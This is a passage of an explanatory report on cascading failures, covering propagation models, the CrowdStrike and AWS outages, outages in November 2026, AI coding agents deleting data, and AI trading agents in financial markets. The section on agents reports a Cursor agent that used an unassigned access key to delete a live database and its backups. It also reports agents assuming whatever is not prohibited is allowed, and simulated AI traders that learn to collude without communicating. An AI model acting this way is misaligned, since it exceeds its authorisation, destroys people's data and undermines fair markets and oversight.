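In a system of 1,000 parts with loads between 50 and 100, a limit of 100 and a P of 0.045, each failure pushes over the limit any part within 0.045 of it. The loads are spread over a range of 50, so there are 0.9 such parts on average, and λ is 0.9. If managers then give more work to the parts that are barely half used, so that loads run from 55 to 100, λ rises to 1. No part carries more than the old maximum, and an inspector who checked only the busiest parts would see no change.

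Keeping λ low requires running the system below its full capacity. Dobson, Carreras and Newman still recommend setting a ceiling for λ below 1, in addition to preventing the initial faults. Engineers can list and block the most likely sequences of failures, but a large system has too many possible sequences to check them all.

In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues simulated a power grid that its operators kept upgrading. In some cases, efforts to prevent small blackouts made large ones more frequent.

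### Networks that depend on each other

A power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint, published in Nature in 2010) models two networks linked in this way. The model pairs each station with one computer. A station or computer works only while its partner works and it stays connected to the main cluster of its own network.

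Suppose some power stations fail at random. Their computers go down, which splits the computer network into pieces. Computers outside the main piece stop working, so more stations fail and the power network breaks up further. This continues until the two networks stabilize or nothing useful remains.

Buldyrev and colleagues found that a single randomly connected network keeps a main cluster as long as its working members average more than one connection each. Two networks that depend on each other need an average of about 2.46. With an average of four connections, a single network can lose up to 75% of its members at random before its main cluster disappears, while the pair collapses after a loss of about 39%. A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair's shared cluster vanishes suddenly, when it still contains about 31% of the members.

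Hubs make a single network more robust against random failures, but they lose that advantage when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a member of the other with few connections. The model pairs members at random and allows no batteries, repairs or second suppliers, so the effect is probably weaker in practice, but its direction is plausible. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, found that a small simulated grid was closer to the critical point when they accounted for how failed lines, cut-off areas and lost supply affect one another.

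Links between networks can also make large cascades less likely. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models two networks in which a part that reaches its limit passes its load to its neighbours, some of them in the other network. Raising the share of parts with an outside link from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a very large cascade in one network by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Adding still more links raised the chance again and made larger cascades possible across the two networks together.

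These results conflict less than they seem to, because a neighbouring grid that can take extra load is a reserve, while a control system that a grid can't run without is one more way for it to fail. AI could be either, depending on whether the grid can keep running with the AI switched off.

### What AI could do to the propagation factor

A better controller should start fewer faults, but total failures can still rise if each fault spreads further. Suppose a system has 100 initial faults a year and a λ of 0.9, meaning that each failure directly causes 0.9 more on average. It will have 1,000 failures a year. If an AI controller halves the initial faults to 50 but raises λ to 0.96, each initial fault leads to an average of 25 failures, including itself, and the total rises to 1,250. The benefit of halving the faults disappears once λ reaches 0.95. In a system that starts with a λ of 0.28, λ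 would have to reach 0.64 to cancel out the same benefit. The danger is greatest in systems that operators already run close to the limit.

The catch rate also affects λ. If each failure would directly cause three more without intervention, and operators stop 70% of those, λ is 0.9. If they stop only 68%, it is 0.96. Automation that acts in milliseconds can easily lower a person's catch rate by two percentage points, especially if that person is out of practice.

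Shared models could also raise λ. If the main controller and its backup run the same model, an input that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other. AI agents can also link systems that used to fail separately, as when one agent has access to a firm's email, payments and building controls. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents made such connections themselves.

The loss of slack is probably the most worrying of these changes, because companies will want it. Software that fills unused capacity saves money every day, and the harm appears only in rare failures. In the example with loads from 50 to 100, losing the slack would raise λ from 0.9 to 1.

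AI could also lower λ. Blocking El Dorado and Amarillo ended the flood on 13 November, and software that recognised it and cut off both sites within seconds might have prevented the ground stop. AI can also help engineers simulate many more of the unlikely sequences they have no time to examine by hand.

But isolation works best on faults that spread by contact, such as a flood of messages. When protective equipment in a power grid disconnects a line, its load shifts to the other lines. Losing a remote radio site does little harm, but cutting off a heavily loaded transmission line because of a false alarm could start the cascade the software was meant to prevent.

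Comparing outage records from before and after a controller is introduced would show which effect is stronger. Utilities already collect this data, but the comparison would be slow. The records used in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* contain 782 cascades a year, so collecting 1,000 would take about 1.3 years, and very few of those would be large.

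## Software updates, outages and AI-written changes

A software update can put the same fault on millions of machines at once, because a company usually sends every customer the same file. The best-documented example is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which involved ordinary software, not AI.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file

Many large organisations run CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, on their Windows computers. Falcon looks for signs of an attack, and CrowdStrike updates it with small files of detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed the computers that received it.

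In February 2024 the company added a new type of rule. Each rule could check 21 pieces of information about an event, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first few rule files had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never tried to read the missing 21st piece.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value for its 21st input. An automatic checker approved the rule because the checker was also built to expect 21 inputs. On customers' computers, CrowdStrike's Falcon software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. Falcon had no bounds check, a line of code that stops a program from reading past the end of a list, so it read whatever came next in memory. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

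Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to GeekWire. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines.

Recovery was slow because Falcon loads early when a computer starts. Many machines crashed, restarted and crashed again, so CrowdStrike couldn't simply send them a corrected file. The fix was to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the bad file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to do this by hand unless their organisation could automate it. More than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

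CrowdStrike added the missing bounds check within six days. It also began releasing rule files in stages, which it had not done before.

### Amazon's automation

People wrote CrowdStrike's bad rule. In the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, automation produced the fault without anyone releasing an update. This was also ordinary automation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the fault in detail.

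DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that turns internet names into numerical addresses. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, the copies interfered with each other:

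1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor applied the newest.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The faster Enactor cleared out old plans, including the one that had just gone into use.

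This left DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia with an empty record. The deletion also stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to fix the record by hand. This kind of error is called a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS ran several Enactors for safety, but their interaction caused the failure, much as Perrow warned that safety devices could.

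The engineers restored the addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases on them, which are records it must renew every few minutes. It now had so many leases to renew that they expired before it could finish, and the failed attempts went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted the managers selectively.

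Another automatic system then tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. Engineers switched that function off at 9:36 a.m., and connections recovered.

AWS's support website was designed to bypass one of its subsystems if the subsystem stopped responding. The subsystem kept responding, but with invalid data, so the website didn't bypass it and customers couldn't open support cases. AI systems are likely to cause this problem often, since they usually fail by giving a wrong answer rather than no answer.

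### The outages of November 2026

Several failures in one week of November 2026 raised the question of whether AI was already causing outages. One was the flight stoppage of 13 November. Others are listed below, with the causes the organisations gave to the press.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services | Dormant software defect |
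| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and account access | Software bug in internal systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Flight departures | Unspecified technology problem |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and other services | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | Unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Internal classified network | Routine maintenance |

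Microsoft has published the most detail about its outage. The defect was in a fix that the company began installing in July on its gateways, the servers that direct traffic to its services. The fix spread worldwide over several weeks and caused no visible trouble for more than three months. Load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older hardware with fewer processor cores, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

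Three ordinary conditions then occurred together. About 14% of the servers were offline for maintenance, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the gateways that handle email, and North American use was at its daily peak. Some servers froze, and automatic systems sent their traffic to others, which froze too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reported that more than 80% were unresponsive in less than two hours, and that a separate barrier that should have contained the failure didn't work.

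Users lost access for nearly 24 hours. Servers that came back froze again under a backlog of traffic, and each one needed two restarts and a patch. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages and ruled out AI tools as a cause.

JPMorgan's failure had milder effects on other banks. Their systems kept working, but their customers' payments slowed down if a Chase account was involved. An FBI official traced the failure to software the bank had released that day to a subset of its systems, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*.

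### Did AI cause them?

The companies deny that AI agents or attackers caused these failures, and no public evidence contradicts them. But many officials and security experts think AI now finds so many security flaws that engineers have to install fixes faster than they can test them, a claim the denials don't address.

The volume of software fixes has certainly grown. About 100,000 software flaws had become public in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that Microsoft had fixed a record of about 1,400 in October, up from about 170 in October 2025. Microsoft bundles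 many fixes into each monthly update, so customers aren't installing 20 times as many updates.

Installing more fixes could still cause more outages, even if each fix is no riskier than before. Suppose one fix in 2,000 breaks something important. A company that installs 60 fixes a month would have such a failure about once every three years, and one that installs 1,200 would have one about every seven weeks. If hurried testing doubles the failure rate, the second company would have more than one a month.

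The evidence for this explanation varies by case and is strongest for the NSA. In October, AI systems helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems didn't come back up after staff installed the fixes, and that this was what happened at the NSA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The NSA's own phrase, "routine maintenance", is consistent with that.

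The claim about the banks comes from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, quoted in Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), and from anonymous sources who described private talks between bank executives and members of Congress. JPMorgan has said only that it had a bug, and the FBI official's account doesn't make clear whether the new software contained security fixes. But Bank of America is clearly under pressure. It hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

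Microsoft installed the faulty fix gradually, and it then ran for three months, so hurried patching is a poor explanation for the company's outage. The flight stoppage began with a router installation, so hurried patching doesn't explain that either.

The week of the Microsoft and flight failures may not have had unusually many outages. Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, compared it with the previous 52 weeks and found that the number of outages was up a little but not significantly, MeriTalk (2026) reported. This is the best evidence that so many failures in one week could be a coincidence. Small outages are common, and after two huge ones journalists and the public were looking for more.

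Karas's comparison has limits. He spoke on 18 November about "last week", which would leave out the failures at JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA. Counting outages also gives an hour-long website failure the same weight as a national ground stop. And if AI-driven patching had been causing more outages for months, the earlier weeks would include some of them. Most likely, hurried patching contributed to some of the failures, and their clustering was mostly chance.

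Waiting to test every fix properly is risky too, because attackers can study a published fix, work out which flaw it repairs and break into systems that haven't installed it. Google has warned that attackers now use AI for this. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck advises defenders to decide which flaws need attention first. Attackers have used only about 1.4% of this year's flaws, so a company that could identify those in time would have to rush very few fixes, but identifying them that early is difficult.

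### When AI agents delete things

AI agents have caused some damage directly, but on a much smaller scale. The most disputed case involves AWS, the best-known company affected. In December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service for customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

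Amazon calls the incident user error and says it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Both accounts could be true, since Kiro could have made a bad choice that it was able to carry out only because of the broad permissions. Amazon now requires another person to review access to live systems.

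The other cases come from the developers who lost the data or from press and blog accounts, so the details are less certain:

- In April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on a Claude Opus model, was doing a routine task for a start-up called PocketOS. It found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database and deleted that database and its backups, according to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*.
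- In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and wiped it. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups restored only some of the data, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported.
- In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links to the live files. While clearing it out, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have restored them, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

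The July and September cases look like ordinary mistakes, because an agent that had known which files were live would presumably have left them alone. In the April case, the agent used a key that nobody had told it to use. This is closer to the pattern OpenAI found in its own agents, which tend to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data protection, so it has an incentive to report many cases. Without the number of tasks that agents completed safely, the count can't be used to calculate how often agents cause damage.

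### Staged release, rollback and least privilege

Engineers have three standard protections against failures like these. In a staged release, an update goes to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if the first group keeps working normally. Automatic rollback restores the previous version when measurements such as crash counts get worse. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access their task requires.

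The table shows which failures each would probably have prevented or greatly reduced. For AI agents, rollback means restoring a backup. JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA have published too little to judge.

| Failure | Staged release | Rollback | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Yes | Not on crashed machines | Possibly |
| AWS, October 2025 | No | No | No |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | No | Too slow | No |
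| Kiro | No | Unclear | Yes |
| PocketOS | No | No, backups deleted | Yes |
| Live database, July 2026 | No | Partly | Yes |
| Live files, September 2026 | No | No, history deleted | Yes |

If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Releasing in stages worked less well for Microsoft, because it catches a fault only if the first group meets the conditions that trigger it. Microsoft's defect appeared only under heavy traffic on newer servers, so even a large first group would not have revealed it on a quiet day.

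Releasing an update in stages also relies on someone noticing the failure. Engineers see a crash at once, but a new version of a language model that gives slightly worse tax advice doesn't cause one, so staging protects customers only if somebody checks the answers that the first group receives.

Rolling back a change requires a good earlier version and a machine that can still receive it. Microsoft's normal tools couldn't quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code. The fault in the AWS outage was itself a kind of accidental rollback, in which an old plan overwrote a newer one.

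Least privilege is the most useful protection against AI agents' mistakes because it works before the agent acts, and nobody can step in during a deletion that takes nine seconds. An agent with read-only access to the live files could have copied them but not deleted them, whatever it misunderstood. Backups are safer under a separate account that the agent can't reach. But somebody has to work out what access each task needs, and an agent with narrow access will stop more often to ask for more. The equivalent for CrowdStrike would have been to read the rule files outside the kernel, where an error would probably have stopped only Falcon. The company says that Windows doesn't yet let a strong security product run entirely outside the kernel.

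Limiting how much an automatic system can do at once would help in some of the remaining cases. AWS is capping how much capacity one of its load balancers, which share traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and separate pools of gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Limits would work for agents too. The September clean-up removed about 55,550 files instead of about 7,300, so a limit of 10,000 deletions without approval would have saved most of the live files.

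## Financial markets

Stock exchanges and brokers already limit how much an automatic system can do at once, because trading programs can lose money faster than people can react. These programs also react to one another. A large sale lowers the price, which can make other programs sell, for example because they are set to sell any share that falls 5%. In the branching model, each sale then sets off further sales.

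The size of the fall also depends on how many buyers there are. Suppose buyers have placed orders for $10 million of a share at each 1% drop in its price. Selling $20 million then lowers the price by 2%. If buyers withdraw half of these orders, perhaps because a sudden fall makes them suspect that somebody has bad news, the same sale lowers it by 4%. The price keeps falling until it is low enough to attract new buyers or the exchange stops trading.

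The two best-documented examples, from 2010 and 2012, involved ordinary trading programs and not modern AI.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The market recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

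US regulators traced the flash crash of May 6, 2010 to an order in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Markets were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the order was completed.

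Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little. They soon sold what they had bought, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

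| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-Mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
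| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at sensible prices |

Just before the pause, the waiting orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the fall to other markets, as Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner at the time, explained in *Crash Cart*.

Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that a person could check the data. When many of these programs stopped together, some shares had no real buyers or sellers left. Orders were then filled at stub quotes, absurd prices that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and the market closed about 3% down.

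The fund had previously sold 75,000 contracts in a single day. That sale took more than five hours, because people entered some of the orders themselves and the programs took account of price and time. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The program did exactly what its instructions required, but the instructions poorly reflected what the fund wanted.

### Who caused it?

CME, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, objected that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume, and that the fund sold more than half of them while the price was recovering. Both points are correct, but they don't rule out the order as a cause of the price fall. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, by 2:45, when there was very little genuine demand, and much of the volume in CME's comparison was the same contracts passing back and forth.

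Economists who examined the exchange's trade records concluded that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling.

In 2015 US authorities offered another explanation for the crash when they charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his family's home in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing is placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to move the price in the trader's favour. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but he had switched off his main program minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Researchers who later tested the accusation did not find that he caused the crash or could have foreseen it. They found that the regulators' earlier account fitted the data, and showed in a simulation how a large sell order could cause such a crash without any bad news.

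The fund's order was therefore probably the trigger, though the market might have absorbed it on a calmer day. Chilton's conclusion that "there was no one culprit" still seems right.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. In the summer of 2012 it updated the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

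Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but a technician forgot one of the eight servers and nobody checked. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. The function had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never tested Power Peg again.

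When the market opened on 1 August, seven of Knight's eight servers worked properly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

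Starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Engineers later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Rolling back an update is normally sensible, but here the earlier version was the faulty one.

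Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff had to spot the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

US rules had required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders since 2011, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about its compliance in March 2012. The SEC (2013) fined the company $12 million in its first case under the rule. By then the loss had pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on leftover test data. It fixed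 that fault but did not check whether other systems could send wrong orders.

### How much trading and lending AI does

Financial firms are adopting AI agents quickly but give few of them much freedom. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two British regulators, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of finance firms used agents, Euronext reported.

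Such surveys count firms rather than the money agents handle, so a bank that uses an agent only to order stationery counts the same as one whose agents trade bonds. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (June 2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited.

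Lenders also use AI to judge who will repay. *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports an April warning from the Bank of England that firms were using AI in both trading and credit risk assessment. A faulty credit model causes losses much more slowly than a faulty trading program. It might approve thousands of bad loans in a year, and the losses would appear only when borrowers stopped paying, so a trading halt would not prevent them.

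Many firms also buy their AI from the same companies. In the regulators' previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, and the top three model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Herding, in which investors ignore what they know and copy others, can inflate bubbles and spread panics. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals, using AI agents instead. Traders took turns trading an asset whose true value was either high or low. Each one saw the earlier trades and a private hint about the value that was usually right.

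| | Finance professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private hint | 46% to 51% | 61% to 97% |
| Decisions driven by other people's trades | about 20% | 0% to 9% |

When the AI agents did set their hints aside, they usually traded against the crowd. This is the best evidence for the optimistic view that AI could damp bubbles and panics. But this tendency is also a weakness, because copying others is sometimes the best decision.

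Suppose the asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each hint is right 70% of the time. Two traders have bought because of favourable hints, and a third trader's hint is unfavourable. It cancels one of the others, leaving one favourable hint, so the asset is worth 70 on average. If the price has only reached 55, the third trader should buy. Lee (2026) explains that one version of the experiment created such situations by making the price respond too slowly. AI agents often missed these opportunities. They took more of them when the researchers told them how to maximise profit, but remained reluctant to follow the crowd.

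A trading firm would almost certainly give its agents such instructions, so real agents may herd more than those in the basic experiment. The models are old (the newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and each simulated trader was an average of four models, which may have smoothed out erratic decisions. The agents made very few rational decisions when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad.

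Another classic experiment lets people trade an asset whose value they can calculate, and they often create a bubble anyway. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI agents kept the price close to the asset's value, and their strategies varied less than people's. This similarity is harmless while the shared strategy is sound, but when the strategy is wrong, fewer traders are left to take the other side.

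The agents' instructions may affect their trades more than their built-in tendencies do. In Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, agents in a simulated stock market closely followed the strategies they were given, even when this lost them money. Firms that write similar instructions would therefore probably get similar trades.

### Selling together without copying

Traders can make the same mistake without copying one another, for example by all selling after reading the same false report. An experiment on herding wouldn't detect this problem. Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested for it in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, using a simulated market in which language models of varying ability traded. More capable models behaved more alike. Adding more of them made the market less risky when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity became a danger when they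 all received the same misinformation.

The reason is the correlation between errors that also defeats voting among models. Mistakes that traders share don't cancel out, however many traders join.

Shared misinformation briefly disrupted markets before language models existed. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. Shares in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within minutes, partly because programs traded on the headline, and recovered once people learned that it was false. A modern model might be better at detecting such a false report, but if one copy missed it, every other copy might too.

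Frequent trading by funds run with AI is another reason for concern. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that these funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. The AI funds seemed to trade even more during the turmoil of March 2020. However, they were few and small, and mostly used older kinds of AI.

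Laboratory evidence so far suggests that AI traders are calmer than people when they have good and varied information. It is much less reassuring about a crisis, when information is poor and everybody is looking at the same headlines. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is studying this in *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They are putting AI portfolio managers in a simulated market to find out what makes them act alike and whether acting alike makes market stress worse.

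### Traders that learn to collude

AI traders could also harm a market by cooperating with each other. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error how to profit from it. If such traders compete, each trades heavily, so the price soon reflects what they know and the profit disappears. The simulated traders learned to trade less heavily, without being told to or being able to communicate, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

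The trading programs reached this result in two ways. Some learned to punish others for trading too aggressively. When the price suggested that another trader had done so, they traded heavily for a while, which wiped out everyone's profit. In noisier markets, the same result came from a flaw in how the programs learned. A program that traded heavily and lost money through bad luck rarely tried it again, so all of them gradually became more cautious.

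Hansen and Lee distinguish this from herding because it involves coordination rather than imitation. It would make prices less informative and give other investors worse terms. It also fits poorly with the law, which usually requires an agreement between people. However, the simulated traders were simple and all learned the same way over a very long time. In a real market, a newcomer using a different method could undercut them.

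Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In 2024, he had said that heads of trading would be held responsible if such systems went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*).

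### What regulators are worried about

The Bank's November assessment also describes a risk that deposits could leave a bank much faster than before if customers' AI agents move money as soon as the bank looks weak or a rival offers more interest. This could happen even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, mostly without AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that legitimate agents could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

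CNA also reported that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed in late 2026 named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about the risks of AI trading, because the contacts' worries included cyberattacks and the debts of AI companies.

British MPs on the Treasury Committee have accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach and asked it to run AI-specific stress tests. In an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejects the accusation but agrees that such tests are useful. Breeden reports no sign yet of advanced AI being used in a way that threatens the whole system, but expects the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. Britain can also directly supervise suppliers that many financial firms depend on, but the government hadn't chosen any by April.

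The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators in the largest economies, warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI could make markets move together more. It has since drawn up 12 practices for financial firms, including testing, management oversight and incident handling. These mainly help each firm control its own systems, so firms that follow all 12 could still sell at the same time.

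### Halts, limits and kill switches

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 is the best example of a trading halt working. It gave buyers time to return, and the E-Mini soon recovered even though the fund's program was still selling. An advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

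Pauses can also shift disruption elsewhere. During the same crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares, but other exchanges didn't. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that regulators thought these different rules had made the disruption worse.

US exchanges introduced common rules for pausing trading in individual shares a month after the crash. These didn't stop Knight's losses in 2012, partly because they didn't apply during the first 15 minutes of trading, when the losses began. The current system, which started in 2013, sets a moving price band for each share and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. On 24 August 2015 it produced 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were in funds that hold a basket of shares, which traders struggled to price when they couldn't trade everything in the basket.

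Trading across the whole US market also halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time, though nobody can know what would have happened without the halts. China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the government dropped it. A trading program that learns from experience could easily learn to sell early for the same reason.

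Trading halts work best when prices fall because buyers have briefly disappeared. They would probably help less in the case Ross and colleagues describe, because models that all rely on the same false report will still rely on it after a five-minute halt unless somebody corrects it. Halts also don't cover bank deposits, which customers can usually move at any hour.

Order limits are the better protection against a single faulty program, and Knight's loss is strong evidence for them, provided the limits block orders automatically. They don't protect against a thousand firms all selling while each stays within its own limits.

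A kill switch disconnects a trading system altogether. Knight needed one and a rule for when to use it, because its engineers kept the system connected while they looked for the fault. But disconnecting it wouldn't have removed the unwanted shares Knight already held, and a firm that stops trading can't reduce its risk.

Breeden has suggested that regulators may need a switch that limits or stops trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Stopping all trading for a few minutes would be much like existing halts. Switching off only the AI traders would be riskier, because some of them would be buyers. In 2010, firms' own safety pauses took so many buyers out of the market that some shares traded for a penny.

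## Power grids

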